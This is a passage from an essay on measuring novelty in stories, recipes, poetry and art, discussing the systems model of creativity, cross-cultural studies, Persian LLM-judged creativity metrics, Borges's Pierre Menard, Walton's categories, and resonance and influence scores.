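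Measures of plot are better suited to finding reused plots. Narrative functions can show that two stories follow the same steps, and *GENIE*, which scores plot and setting separately, could show that only the setting is new. But the result depends on how abstractly the plot is described. "Someone solves a problem" fits most stories, while "a girl saves her village by holding a festival" describes a pattern that readers would recognise. Programs that compare plots usually use a language model to write these descriptions, so people need to check a sample of them.

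### When the plot should stay the same

Templated localisation is sometimes what the user wants. If a school system uses one story to test reading in several countries, the events have to stay the same so that all pupils answer the same questions. A health agency might want every version of a story about vaccination to contain the same advice. Familiar names and foods can make such a story easier to relate to without changing its content, and Bhatt and colleagues accept that templated localisation may be the right choice for this purpose.

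Even then, someone has to check that each replacement fits the plot. In one story that Bhagat and colleagues collected, a girl in Kolkata buys a ticket on her school bus, which makes sense only on a public bus. If the plot depended on a lost ticket, changing the type of bus would ruin it.

A request for a story about honesty for an Indian child could mean a local version of a standard tale or a new story based on life in India. A template is enough for the first, but a model that only changes the names offers very little to someone who wants the second. If many people get stories from a model this way, children in different countries will read the same plots and learn the same lessons.

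## How communities weigh novelty against fit and tradition

Somebody has to decide whether a new version of a story or a dish is different enough to count as new and good enough to keep. An editor and a parent may judge the same bedtime story differently. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi built a theory of creativity around these decisions.

### The systems model

Csikszentmihalyi (2014) argues in *Implications of a Systems Perspective for the Study of Creativity* that creativity is a social and cultural event as well as a mental one. His systems model consists of a person, a domain and a field. The domain is everything a community hands down in some line of work. *A systems approach to creative flourishing*, which summarises the model, gives techniques, the art in galleries and family recipes as examples. The field consists of the people who decide what may join the domain, such as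 editors, curators and teachers.

In-Mind's *Creativity is More Than a Trait* uses a school art contest as an example. A child sees that the pictures hanging in the hallway are all landscapes and paints a scene in space instead. The judges, who are the field in this example, accept or reject it. If they hang it up, next year's children will see it among the landscapes, and space will be a less surprising subject. If they reject it, it may still go on the family's refrigerator, where the parents are the field.

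A reference set is an attempt to record the domain, but a novelty score has no component that represents the field. In the systems model, the field decides which artefacts are worth having, using rules that Wiggins left unspecified.

Csikszentmihalyi came to the model partly through evidence from art students. The young women in art schools showed at least as much creative potential as the men, but twenty years later several of the men had achieved outstanding recognition and none of the women had. This is good evidence that recognition depends on more than ability, but it doesn't show what held the women back. The field may have decided against them, for example if galleries turned down their paintings, or they may instead have had less time and money to paint.

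The example also shows a problem with using the model as a definition of creativity. If creativity requires the field's acceptance, then a painter whom prejudiced galleries rejected was not creative, which seems wrong. The model is more useful for describing how new things enter a tradition than for deciding which ones deserve to enter it.

How much novelty people value also depends on the field. According to *Creativity across domains*, scientists mostly add to existing work, technologists aim to disrupt it, and modern artists aspire to uniqueness. These are very broad generalisations, but a distance from earlier work that a gallery would welcome could easily count against a hymn. *On the connection between creativity and aesthetics* adds that makers and audiences tend to see novelty and beauty as competing, and that extreme novelty seldom appeals to people.

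### Does the West prize novelty and the East prize fit?

A popular generalisation is that Eastern and Western civilisations value novelty differently. In a research review, *How Does Culture Shape Creativity?*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) write that Westerners see creativity as a break with tradition, while Easterners see it as reinterpreting or rediscovering tradition. They add that people in the East care more about usefulness than novelty, while people in the West care about novelty at least as much as usefulness.

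Several experiments seem to support this. *Fostering Creativity and Critical Thinking in College* lists three, which compared Israelis with Singaporeans, Dutch with Koreans, and Americans with Taiwanese. In each, the Asian group came up with more useful or appropriate ideas and the other group with more original ones. But these results are mostly about what people produce. A Singaporean who proposes a sensible idea in an experiment may still admire a strange one in a novel, and what people admire matters more for judging cultural products.

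Management writers use the same contrast. *Cross cultural creativity in organizations* cites Toyota's Global Body Line as an example of Eastern incremental improvement. The system uses one master brace to hold the parts of different car models during welding, whereas each model previously needed its own. The paper's comparison with Western consumer products such as Apple TV is odd because factories everywhere improve their welding in steps, so the difference may be between industries rather than cultures.

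Some of the evidence that Shao and colleagues review also doesn't fit the contrast well. When researchers asked Chinese students in Beijing, Guangzhou, Taipei and Hong Kong to describe a creative person, all four groups named originality, innovativeness and imagination. In other studies, Chinese descriptions were distinctive because they also included inspiring people and contributing to society, and hardly ever included a sense of humour. This suggests extra requirements rather than a weaker interest in novelty. Niu and Sternberg (2006), in *The Philosophical Roots of Western and Eastern Conceptions of Creativity*, conclude that ancient Chinese ideas of creativity didn't necessarily include novelty but that modern Eastern ones do.

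Paletz and Peng (2008) asked students in China, Japan and the United States to evaluate products that varied in novelty and appropriateness. Novelty mattered in all three countries, and appropriateness mattered more to the American and Japanese students than to the Chinese students. A simple contrast between East and West predicts neither the difference between China and Japan nor the similarity between Japan and the United States.

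In a more recent experiment, *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* (op 't Hof, Hu and colleagues, 2025), students in China, students in the Netherlands and two chatbots, the Chinese Kimi and the American ChatGPT-3.5, wrote short stories around three given sentences. The writers were asked for either a very creative story or a common, not very creative one. The researchers drew 16 stories at random, four from each source, translated them so that each was available in Chinese and English, and replaced names that would have revealed the culture. Then 30 new judges from each of the four groups rated every story from 1 to 6 for creativity, originality and appropriateness, with each new chatbot conversation counting as one judge.

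Both the Chinese and the Western judges found the Chinese stories more original, although the researchers had expected both groups to favor the Western ones. Each group rated the stories from its own culture as more appropriate. This is consistent with the idea that people are better at seeing the point of something from their own culture, and it doesn't suggest that only one group cares about fit.

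The study also allows a rough test of how judges weigh the two qualities. If fit were a large part of creativity for Chinese readers, they should have found the appropriate stories creative too. The correlation between the two ratings was very low among the Chinese students and negative among the students in the Netherlands. It was higher in the Chinese group, as the contrast predicts, but with 16 stories a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

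Four stories per source is also so few that one exceptionally inventive Chinese student could account for much of the difference in originality. The cultural comparisons combine students with chatbots, so they don't show that the students alone would have favoured their own side. The experiment is better evidence against confident claims about East and West than for any new claim.

### Contests between countries

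Chua, Roth and Lemoine (2015) studied real contests on a crowdsourcing platform where companies set creative tasks, such as coming up with an idea for an advertisement, and people anywhere can enter. They examined who entered and who won contests for each country, and how this related to countries' cultural tightness, meaning how strong a country's social norms are and how little it tolerates people who depart from them.

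According to a post on the LSE Business Review blog, people from tight cultures were less likely than people from loose ones to enter foreign contests, and less likely to win if they did. Tight countries were also less receptive to foreign ideas. However, tightness could be an advantage when people worked for their own country or a culturally similar one. For example, a Turkish retailer would be more likely to choose a Turkish entry, probably because someone who grew up with the country's many unwritten rules can tell which ideas will suit customers there.

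The researchers' examples of tight cultures include Turkey, India and Singapore, and their examples of loose ones include Brazil, Israel and the Netherlands, so the results don't divide the world into East and West. Success depended on the pairing of maker and audience. The same advertisement could win in Istanbul and lose in Amsterdam, but a novelty score calculated from its text alone would be the same in both places.

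The data on winners don't show whether the losing ideas lacked novelty, fit or polish, because winning a contest requires all three. An Indian company, for example, might reject a foreign idea because it is too new or because it gets a custom wrong. The people choosing were also clients with a product to sell, so they represent only one kind of field. Chua presents this as a strength in Turner's *Creativity's Culture Challenge*, a university feature about his research, where he says that "a great idea won't sell unless the people accept it".

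Chua also suggests that tight cultures make people cautious, because they expect punishment for mistakes. Caution can affect how new an idea looks. Zhou and colleagues (2017) found that people who concentrate on possible gains see more novelty in novel ideas than people who concentrate on avoiding losses. They also found effects of organisational culture. Two judges from the same city may therefore disagree about how new something is before they consider its value.

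### Creativity within a tradition

In many traditions the maker is supposed to stay close to earlier work. Japanese court poets turned this into a technique called honkadori, or allusive variation, in which a poet borrows part of a well-known older poem and does something new with it. Fujiwara no Teika, who died in 1241, limited the borrowing to two of the old poem's five lines plus three or four syllables, and said the poet ought to change the subject, for instance from love to the seasons. A poem that used the full allowance would take about half of its 31 syllables from the older poem.

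One of Teika's best-known poems builds on a verse from the *Man'yōshū*, an eighth-century anthology. In the old poem, a traveller complains of the rain at the Sano crossing, where there isn't a house in sight. In Teika's version, a traveller at the same crossing, in snow at dusk, finds nowhere to stop his horse and brush off his sleeves. Teika keeps the place and the lack of shelter, but changes the rain to snow and the complaint to a quiet scene.

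A score based on wording would rate Teika's poem as almost entirely new, since it shares little more with the old poem than the name of the crossing. A score based on the situations in the two poems would rate it as close to a copy. Neither score would help much in judging how good the variation is. Teika's readers knew the old poem and could enjoy what he had done to it, so the resemblance was part of the achievement. A poet who borrowed two full lines, which the rules allowed and the form invited, would lose a large part of the wording score.

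Boden would call this exploratory creativity. Such borrowing happens in the West too. Beethoven, for example, wrote 33 variations on a waltz by his publisher. *Creativity as emulation* argues that nearly all creators work this way, inheriting a line of traditional products and adding variants to it. It criticises tests of divergent thinking for leaving out that inheritance and giving isolated people tasks unconnected to earlier or later work.

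Traditions differ in how much variation people welcome, and where. A cook may be free to change the vegetables in a dish but not the grain. A measure that counts all changed words equally, as the recipe measures did, can't represent such a rule. A list of the fixed parts would help, but only people who know the dish could write it.

### Traditions that people made recently

Building a reference set of traditional works requires knowing what the tradition is, and historians have shown that this is often less settled than it looks. *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), a collection edited by Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, describes customs that seem ancient but were invented fairly recently, often to give a nation or an institution a dignified past. In the best-known chapter, Hugh Trevor-Roper argues that an English ironmaster designed the short kilt in the eighteenth century, and that clans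 got their own separate tartans even later. Other historians dispute parts of his account of the kilt.

If someone builds a reference set of Highland dress from Victorian descriptions, a clan tartan will score as traditional, though the same tartan would have been a novelty a century earlier. The score would be correct for the texts in the set, but it would be a mistake to treat those texts as a record of what Highlanders had always worn.

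Arjun Appadurai's essay *How to Make a National Cuisine* (1988) describes something similar in Indian food. He studied English-language cookbooks from the decades after independence, written mostly for middle-class women in cities who had moved between regions and wanted to cook their neighbours' food as well as their own. The books combined regional dishes into a shared Indian cuisine, but they reduced some regions to a few typical dishes and left others out.

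That process matters for recipe data because a collection of English-language "Indian" recipes probably contains many dishes that reached it through such books. Compared with that collection, a village dish that the cookbook writers left out would score as new, while a restaurant standard would score as traditional even for a family that had never eaten it. Neither score is good evidence of what is new to the people who cook the dish.

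A country is therefore a crude unit of culture, even with perfect labels. It groups together people with very different traditions and separates people who cook the same food on either side of a border. Chua told Turner that he planned to map cultural tightness across Chinese provinces, although researchers usually describe China as a single tight culture. Carichon and colleagues' method also allows units other than country, and they mention religion as one. It needs texts about a cultural product and an explicit variable that links each product to a community. Grouping recipes by region, religion or class would require better labels than their titles usually provide.

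### Two measures for Persian

Another approach is to build a measure for one literary language from the start. Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, collected 4,371 short Persian texts from websites, averaging about 26 words each. The topics include love, despair, Father's Day and Nowruz, the Persian New Year. Ordinary people wrote most of the texts, and some would suit a greeting card. The collection therefore represents the Persian of the web much better than that of the classical poets.

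Tourajmehr and colleagues scored texts by adapting the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a long-established set of psychological tests that rate originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. Fluency in the original tests is the number of ideas a person produces. The researchers thought counting ideas would be unfair to Persian writing, which often conveys them implicitly or through a metaphor in one sentence. They redefined fluency as a judgement of fit, based on whether a text is grammatical, sounds natural to a Persian reader, and would suit a literary text or a conversation.

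One of their three questions about originality is whether the sentence resembles famous sentences, poems or proverbs, and another is whether it contains a simile, metaphor, antithesis or hyperbole. So a writer loses credit for echoing a famous poem but gains credit for using the devices common in such poems. A reader who admired a skilful echo, as Teika's readers did, would have no way to record that admiration.

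Two people rated 100 texts written by humans and 100 by GPT-3.5 on five-point scales. The researchers compared two language models' ratings with the average of the two people's ratings. The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when they agree no better than chance.

| Comparison | Originality | Fluency | Flexibility | Elaboration |
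|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, human texts | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Two people, generated texts | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and people, human texts | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and people, generated texts | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o and people, human texts | 0.64 | −0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o and people, generated texts | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

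Tourajmehr and colleagues describe the agreement between the two raters as strong. For human texts, this holds for originality and elaboration, but agreement is a modest 0.42 for fluency, the dimension they had redesigned for Persian. The raters also knew the questions very well, because the researchers wrote the questions and did the scoring themselves. They note that none of them has formal training in Persian literary studies.

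As the study's judge, Claude rated texts by six models. Qwen2.5 scored highest for originality (3.63 out of 5) and lowest for fluency (2.51). GPT-4.1 had almost perfect fluency (4.99) but low originality, perhaps because it put a simile in each of its 100 texts. A score that measured only novelty would have ranked Qwen2.5 first, even though its sentences are the ones Persian readers are most likely to find unnatural.

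A year later, most of the same researchers produced *CLIN*, which replaces the judge with formulas for originality, fluency and elaboration. It measures fluency by grouping words with similar embeddings and counting the groups. The count had a correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings. This method returns to counting ideas, which the first study had rejected as biased against Persian. *CLIN* measures elaboration by counting the different words in a text, leaving out very common ones such as "and". This gave the highest correlation, 0.67, but longer texts usually contain both more words and more detail, so much of the result may come from length.

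Noise in the human ratings limits how well any formula could match them. The five raters were graduate students using a three-point scale, and the reliability of their average ratings was only 0.395 for originality, 0.489 for creativity and 0.557 for elaboration, where 1 would mean no noise. Even a perfect measure of originality would therefore correlate with the ratings at only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.395), or somewhat higher if the raters differed mainly in strictness. The originality score's correlation of 0.45 is respectable given that limit.

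But it is respectable only for originality. *CLIN* has no formula for attractiveness, emotion or creativity as a whole, which its designers left to future work. So far, the method has dealt with the parts of the problem that looked easiest to count.

### How far better reference sets and local judges help

A defender of novelty scores can argue that all these problems have practical solutions. For example, a couscous recipe's score would be meaningful if the recipe were compared with ones that Moroccans wrote in Arabic and French, and Moroccan cooks rated the result. This argument is largely right. A local reference set would stop a model from getting credit for an idea that is ordinary where it came from, such as the mango with chilli that the Norwegian cook would find novel. The Persian studies also show that a small team can build a usable collection for a language that most creativity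 research doesn't cover.

Smaller communities leave fewer texts, and a small reference set makes ordinary things look new. Someone must also decide which texts belong in the set. For Indian food, that means choosing among cookbooks, restaurants and home kitchens. One option is to score each work against several reference sets and publish all the results. Readers can then see whether a dish is new against every set, in which case the choice of set hardly matters, or only against the cookbooks.

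Researchers cannot tell from a reference set how much novelty a community wants. They could estimate it by collecting local ratings and finding the distance from tradition at which ratings are highest. This method would probably work for a narrow form with stable tastes. But all the information about value would come from the ratings, and researchers would have to collect new ones for each form and community, and again when tastes changed.

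Using local judges is therefore the more important change. In the story experiment by op 't Hof and colleagues, the average appropriateness scores from the four types of judge were uncorrelated with each other, so an outsider's opinion of fit may be a poor substitute for an insider's. With only 16 stories, though, the lack of correlation could be partly due to chance.

Reliable local judgements also take more people than most studies use. Applying the standard Spearman–Brown formula to the reliability figures for *CLIN* shows that an average rating would need about 31 similar raters for originality and 21 for creativity to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target. Longer texts, a finer scale or more experienced readers might reduce those numbers.

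Evidence from 2025 models suggests that language models can't yet replace costly human ratings. When *CLIN* reworded its questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new fluency scores correlated at only 0.33 with its old ones. Showing models examples of how Persian speakers had rated other texts didn't help, and generally made agreement worse in the pilot tests.

Researchers also have to choose which locals to ask. Graduate students are convenient, but they aren't the editors and poets who decide what enters Persian literature. Gatekeepers have biases too, as the careers of the women art students suggest, and judges in a tight culture may reject a good idea because it came from abroad. A panel can accurately report what a community accepts and still be unfair to the person who made the work. Moroccan restaurant chefs and grandmothers might rate the same couscous very differently, and the average could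 misrepresent both groups.

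## Identical words, different works: context and later influence

Better reference sets and local judges would make novelty scores more meaningful. But some philosophers think two works with exactly the same words can still differ in meaning, originality and merit. If they are right, comparing words can't always show whether a cultural product is new.

### Pierre Menard's *Quixote*

In Jorge Luis Borges's short story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939), a French writer of the early twentieth century sets out to write *Don Quixote*. He wants to arrive at the same words as Cervantes on his own, without transcribing or modernising the novel, and he manages two chapters and part of a third.

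The narrator, an admirer of Menard, then compares a passage from each writer. The passages are identical, including the phrase "truth, whose mother is history". He considers Cervantes's phrase, written in 1605, a conventional flourish in praise of history. But he thinks Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James, used it to express the startling idea that historical truth is what we judge to have happened. He finds Menard's style archaic and affected, whereas Cervantes wrote easily in the Spanish of his day, but he still thinks Menard's version is far richer.

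Menard's chapters have an n-gram novelty of zero against any corpus that contains *Don Quixote*. Comparing meanings or plots instead of words also gives a distance of zero, because any program that turns texts into embeddings, topics or plot summaries will produce the same result for two identical texts.

Borges is partly making fun of his narrator, who may just be flattering Menard, so the story doesn't prove that the two works differ. For a less fanciful case, suppose a wartime leaflet contains a recipe for nettle soup, and eighty years later an expensive restaurant prints the same recipe, word for word, in its cookbook. In the leaflet, the soup is a way to cope with shortages, but in the cookbook it is a fashionable dish that most of the customers have never tasted.

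### Walton's categories

The American philosopher Kendall Walton explained how context could make such a difference in "Categories of Art" (1970). He argues that a work's effect on us depends on the category in which we perceive it. A feature is standard for a category if it helps to qualify a work as a member, contra-standard if it tends to disqualify the work, and variable if it can differ from one member to the next. Flatness is standard for paintings, so we don't think a portrait shows a flat person. We pay attention to the colours and shapes, which are variable.

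Walton's best-known example, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), is an imaginary society that makes "guernicas" instead of paintings. Guernicas are reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but they can have any surface, such as rolling or jagged. People there would see Picasso's picture as a perfectly flat guernica. For them the figures would be standard and the flatness variable, the reverse of how we see it. Walton thinks the picture, which we find violent and dynamic, might strike them as cold or dull.

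He thinks a work has the properties it seems to have when people perceive it in a correct category, so the two reactions need not be equally good. Four considerations help decide which categories are correct: how many of the work's features are standard for the category, whether the work is better when people perceive it in that category, what the artist intended, and whether the artist's society recognised the category. The last two are historical facts that nobody can discover just by examining the work.

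In 1970 Walton doubted that the aesthetic properties of literature were perceptual at all. In a later essay, *Aesthetic Properties*, he mostly accepts an extension of his argument to texts. A reader can experience a text as a detective story or as written in Hemingway's style, and its features can be standard or variable for that category.

Like a reference set, a category determines which features of a text count as ordinary. An unsolved murder is unusual in a detective story but not in a newspaper. Walton's argument therefore gives researchers a reason to prefer one reference set to another, but it also implies that two texts with the same words may need different sets.

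People don't always need to look up a work's history. Walton points out that after enough exposure to works of a certain kind, we tend to perceive new ones in the right category automatically, so local judges can supply context that nobody has written down. Such familiarity wouldn't help Menard, because a Spanish reader who found one of his pages unsigned would naturally think Cervantes wrote it.

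### Danto's indiscernible objects

In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace*, the American philosopher Arthur Danto (1974) argues from three squares of primed canvas that look exactly alike. One is a picture of the void, another is a painting that its artist has decided isn't about anything, and the third is a blank canvas that no one has painted on yet. The first two are artworks and only the first has a subject, but we can't tell which is which by looking.

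Danto then imagines a centrifuge that flings paint onto a canvas and happens to produce an exact likeness of Rembrandt's *The Polish Rider*. He thinks the result would have no meaning, because a thing's meaning depends partly on what caused it, which its surface doesn't reveal. He applies the same idea to speech. A person who quotes a remark refers to it, but an echo of the remark isn't about anything, even if it sounds the same.

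The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that experts could learn to tell any two paintings apart, however alike they are. Danto replied that a perfect likeness is at least logically possible. Written texts avoid this problem because two strings of letters can be identical.

These examples concern meaning and whether something is art. They support a conclusion about novelty only if a new meaning can make a work new. This is easy to accept for cultural products, because their meaning depends on a community's shared practices. The examples tell us less about generated text. A language model isn't much like a centrifuge, because its sentences get their form from what people wrote in its training data. They are therefore causally connected to meaningful language, though in a different way from an author's sentences.

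### One text, one work

Goodman and Elgin take the opposite view of Menard. As *Hugh Kenner and the Origin of the Work of Art* explains, they hold that a text's identity depends only on its arrangement of letters, spaces and punctuation marks, not on what it says or refers to. Cervantes produced this arrangement first, so he is the author and Borges's title is a mistake.

*Can Pierre Menard be the author of Don Quixote?* discusses two further reasons, which it credits to Wreen, for thinking of Menard as a copyist. Menard had read the book before he began, and he intended to produce an identical text.

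On this view, the narrator has found a new interpretation of an old book, and anyone who thinks of William James while reading Cervantes could find it too. This account is simpler, and it also explains why a student who hands in someone else's poem can't call it a new work because the student and the poet have led different lives.

Whether Menard's Quixote is a separate work from Cervantes's matters less for measurement than it seems, because a novelty score of zero misses something either way. If it is a separate work, the score misses what is new about it. If it is the same work, zero is the right score for the text, but it misses the new interpretation, which could change how a community reads the book.

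### What follows for novelty scores

If a score depends only on a text y and a reference set R, two texts with the same words must get the same score against the same R. Such a score can't distinguish Menard's passage from Cervantes's, or the restaurant's soup from the leaflet's. Wording therefore doesn't always determine cultural novelty, though the argument doesn't show how often that matters. People almost never write long identical texts independently, so the argument also doesn't show that scores are wrong about two ordinary stories with different words.

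Context can distinguish identical texts. If researchers record dates and compare each text only with earlier ones, Cervantes's passage will be largely new in 1605, while Menard's will score zero for novelty. This is the opposite of the narrator's verdict. To capture what he noticed, a program would have to interpret each passage in light of its author and date. Researchers could give a language model those facts, ask it what each passage claims, and compare the claims instead of the words.

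Researchers can consider a text's context and later influence only if someone recorded the relevant facts. A page in a web corpus may have no named author, an unreliable date and no sign of whether the writer was joking. For a generated story, researchers might know the prompt and the model but not whether the person who requested it read it to a child, published it as a parody or deleted it.

### Novelty, transience and resonance

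Dates also let researchers look at what came after a text. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, did this for 44,913 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. They described each speech as a mixture of 100 topics, which a program identified from words that tend to occur together. They then calculated

novelty = the average of D_KL(sⱼ‖sⱼ₋d) for d = 1 to w

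transience = the average of D_KL(sⱼ‖sⱼ₊d) for d = 1 to w

resonance = novelty − transience,

where sⱼ is the topic mixture of speech j, w is the number of speeches considered in each direction, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Novelty is high if a speech differs from those before it, and transience is high if it differs from those after it.

Suppose there are only two topics, taxes and the Church, and w is 1. The previous speech was 75% about taxes and 25% about the Church, and the new speech reverses these proportions. Its novelty is 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.75) + 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.25), or about 0.79 bits. Its resonance depends on what the next speaker does:

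| Next speech (taxes / Church) | Novelty | Transience | Resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 25% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 25% / 75% | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |

In the first row, the next speaker ignores the change of subject, while in the last row the conversation stays on the new subject. Resonance can also be negative. If a speaker repeats the previous mixture just before someone else changes the subject, the novelty is 0 and the resonance is −0.79.

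Resonance can't exceed novelty, because transience can't be below zero. Menard's chapters could still have resonance even though they repeat Cervantes's words, because novelty is measured only against the previous w texts. If those texts were the previous year's novels, his chapters would look very unusual, and they would have high resonance if other novelists then began to write like that.

### Influence in a revolutionary parliament

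More novel speeches usually had higher transience, but resonance still tended to rise with novelty. Barron and colleagues call this an innovation bias. The bias held for windows of up to about 100 speeches, or roughly a day of debate.

The table gives averages for several speakers, and for speeches that introduced new business from a committee, using a window of 36 speeches. Values are in standard deviations from the average speech. The last column shows how much resonance differed from the level expected given the novelty.

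| Speaker | Novelty | Resonance | Difference from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pétion (left) | 0.10 | 0.28 | +0.25 |
| Robespierre (left) | 0.11 | 0.18 | +0.14 |
| Cazalès (right) | −0.44 | 0.08 | +0.21 |
| Maury (right) | −0.46 | 0.07 | +0.20 |
| Vernier (left) | 0.55 | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| Committees, new business | 1.31 | 0.12 | −0.27 |

Robespierre and Pétion introduced new patterns that later speakers kept using. Maury and Cazalès kept to the subject under discussion and got others to do the same, an influence that a novelty score would not measure. But the differences are small. Robespierre's average resonance was less than a fifth of a standard deviation above the overall average. Many of his speeches must therefore have had less resonance than speeches by obscure deputies.

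Low resonance doesn't necessarily mean failure. Vernier was a specialist in taxation, and Barron and colleagues suggest that speakers like him either had little lasting influence or settled questions so thoroughly that the debate moved on. From about the end of October 1790, the committees' most novel proposals also had unusually low resonance, because the parliament was increasingly accepting them with little discussion.

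High resonance can also mislead. If the parliament had scheduled an afternoon debate on Church property, the first speaker would get credit for a change of subject that was already on the agenda. Influence also doesn't make a speech good. Robespierre later led the Committee of Public Safety, which executed thousands of people, including many of the speakers in the study.

### Originality and influence in paintings

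Elgammal and Saleh (2015), in *Quantifying Creativity in Art Networks*, define a creative painting as one that is both original and influential, so influence takes the place of value. Their program measures how similar each painting looks to earlier ones. Suppose similarities above 0.5 count as high. If a 1910 painting has a similarity of 0.8 to one from 1900, it looks derivative, and credit passes from it to the earlier painting with a weight of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the similarity is only 0.2, the later painting looks original and receives the credit instead, with a weight of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

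The score for painting i is

C(i) = (1 − α)/N + α × the sum over j of wᵢⱼ × C(j)/W(j),

where N is the number of paintings, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the credit that painting j passes to painting i, and W(j) is the total weight of all the credit that j passes on. Credit from a high-scoring painting therefore counts for more. The main results use α = 0.15, which means that the paintings share 85% of the credit equally and only 15% depends on similarity.

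In a collection of 1,710 works, those with high scores included Munch's *The Scream*, Picasso's *Ladies of Avignon* and several of Malevich's abstract paintings from 1915. A grid painting by Mondrian also scored very high, but it was wrongly dated to 1910, when he actually painted it in about 1936.

That mistake gave Elgammal and Saleh the idea for a test in which they deliberately changed the dates of paintings. The scores of Impressionist paintings rose 14.7% on average when the paintings were moved back to around 1600, and those of Baroque paintings fell 10.2% when they were moved forward to around 1900. The score depends on a painting's date as well as its image, so the same picture can score differently at different times.

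The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) objects that moving a work back in time shouldn't make it more creative. The objection seems wrong about originality, because an Impressionist landscape would have been extraordinary in 1600. It is stronger for influence. If dated 1910, Mondrian's painting could get credit for resembling the grids he painted in the 1920s, as if it had inspired them. The program can't distinguish influence from a shared teacher or a wrong date. Elgammal and Saleh include the equal share partly to allow for resemblance without influence, but every painting gets the same allowance.

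The researchers can also change how much originality and influence count. Among 5,256 religious paintings, giving more weight to originality favoured modern works, while giving more weight to influence favoured early ones. Leonardo's *Last Supper* scored lower for originality than Ghirlandaio's 1476 version. The program mostly compared subject matter and composition, so it could easily miss what Leonardo did differently with the same scene.

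### Popularity and enjoyment in fan fiction

Popularity is another possible substitute for value, and websites record it automatically. For *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online* (2019, revised 2023), Jing, DeDeo and colleagues collected 671,908 fan-written stories set in 23 fictional worlds, such as those of Marvel and Sherlock Holmes. The stories are free and mostly unadvertised, so price and advertising have little influence on their popularity.

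A story's novelty score was based on how much its mixture of topics differed from the average mixture in the previous six months of stories about the same world. One story in the top 0.1% consists of the sentence "I am Groot" repeated 437 times. It is quite a good joke for readers who know that the Marvel character Groot says little else, but the score depends only on the repetition.

More novel stories tended to get fewer views, comments, bookmarks and kudos (the website's version of likes). An increase of 0.1 in novelty was associated with about 11.8% fewer kudos. Engagement appeared to rise slightly among the most novel stories, but the estimates there are very uncertain.

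The number of kudos per view, by contrast, generally rose with novelty, although it was highest at moderate levels. Suppose a conventional story gets 10,000 views and 500 kudos, and a strange one gets 1,000 views and 80 kudos. The conventional story is much more popular, but the strange one gets kudos from 8% of its views instead of 5%. Jing and colleagues conclude that familiarity attracts readers while novelty increases their enjoyment.

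The evidence about enjoyment is weaker than the evidence about popularity. Readers can leave kudos on a story only once but may view it many times as new chapters appear, so long serials tend to have fewer kudos per view. Long serials also tend to be less novel. The correlation between novelty and kudos per view is 0.33, but it falls to about 0.22 after controlling for the number of chapters, as calculated from the published correlations. In the researchers' own regression, which also controls for chapters, the effect of novelty is still positive but small. But when they measured novelty by individual words instead of topics, the most novel stories no longer had more kudos per view than the least novel.

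People who open a strange story have chosen it, often after reading a summary, so their approval doesn't show that other readers would enjoy it. Fan fiction readers also come for characters they already know, which may make them less interested in novelty than readers of other fiction.

### Time and distribution

Influence takes time to appear. *Creativity and Machine Learning* points out that the newest paintings in Elgammal and Saleh's network have no successors, so their scores depend on novelty alone. The same would be true of a story that a model has just generated.

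It's hard to know how long to wait before measuring a work's influence. Emily Dickinson wrote nearly 1,800 poems but published only about ten before she died in 1886. A resonance score calculated that year would have shown almost no influence on other people's poetry. Her poems became influential after other people published them, although they had been just as good before.

Influence also depends on distribution, because artists can't borrow from work they have never encountered. Even when they do borrow, the researcher's collection may not include the original. If every painter in a valley learned from the same village altarpiece, but nobody photographed it, it would get no credit, and the first of their paintings to appear online might look like the source.

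Language models can cause the opposite error by spreading a phrase widely, as they have with the name "Elara Voss". A measure of novelty and resonance could rate the first story with that name as highly influential, even if none of the later authors had read it and all got the name from a model.

Researchers could partly correct for distribution by estimating what share of the people who encountered a work later borrowed from it, much as Jing and colleagues divided kudos by views. A fan fiction website could supply some of the data. But nobody knows how many people have heard a recipe that neighbours pass on in conversation, let alone how many changed their cooking because of it.
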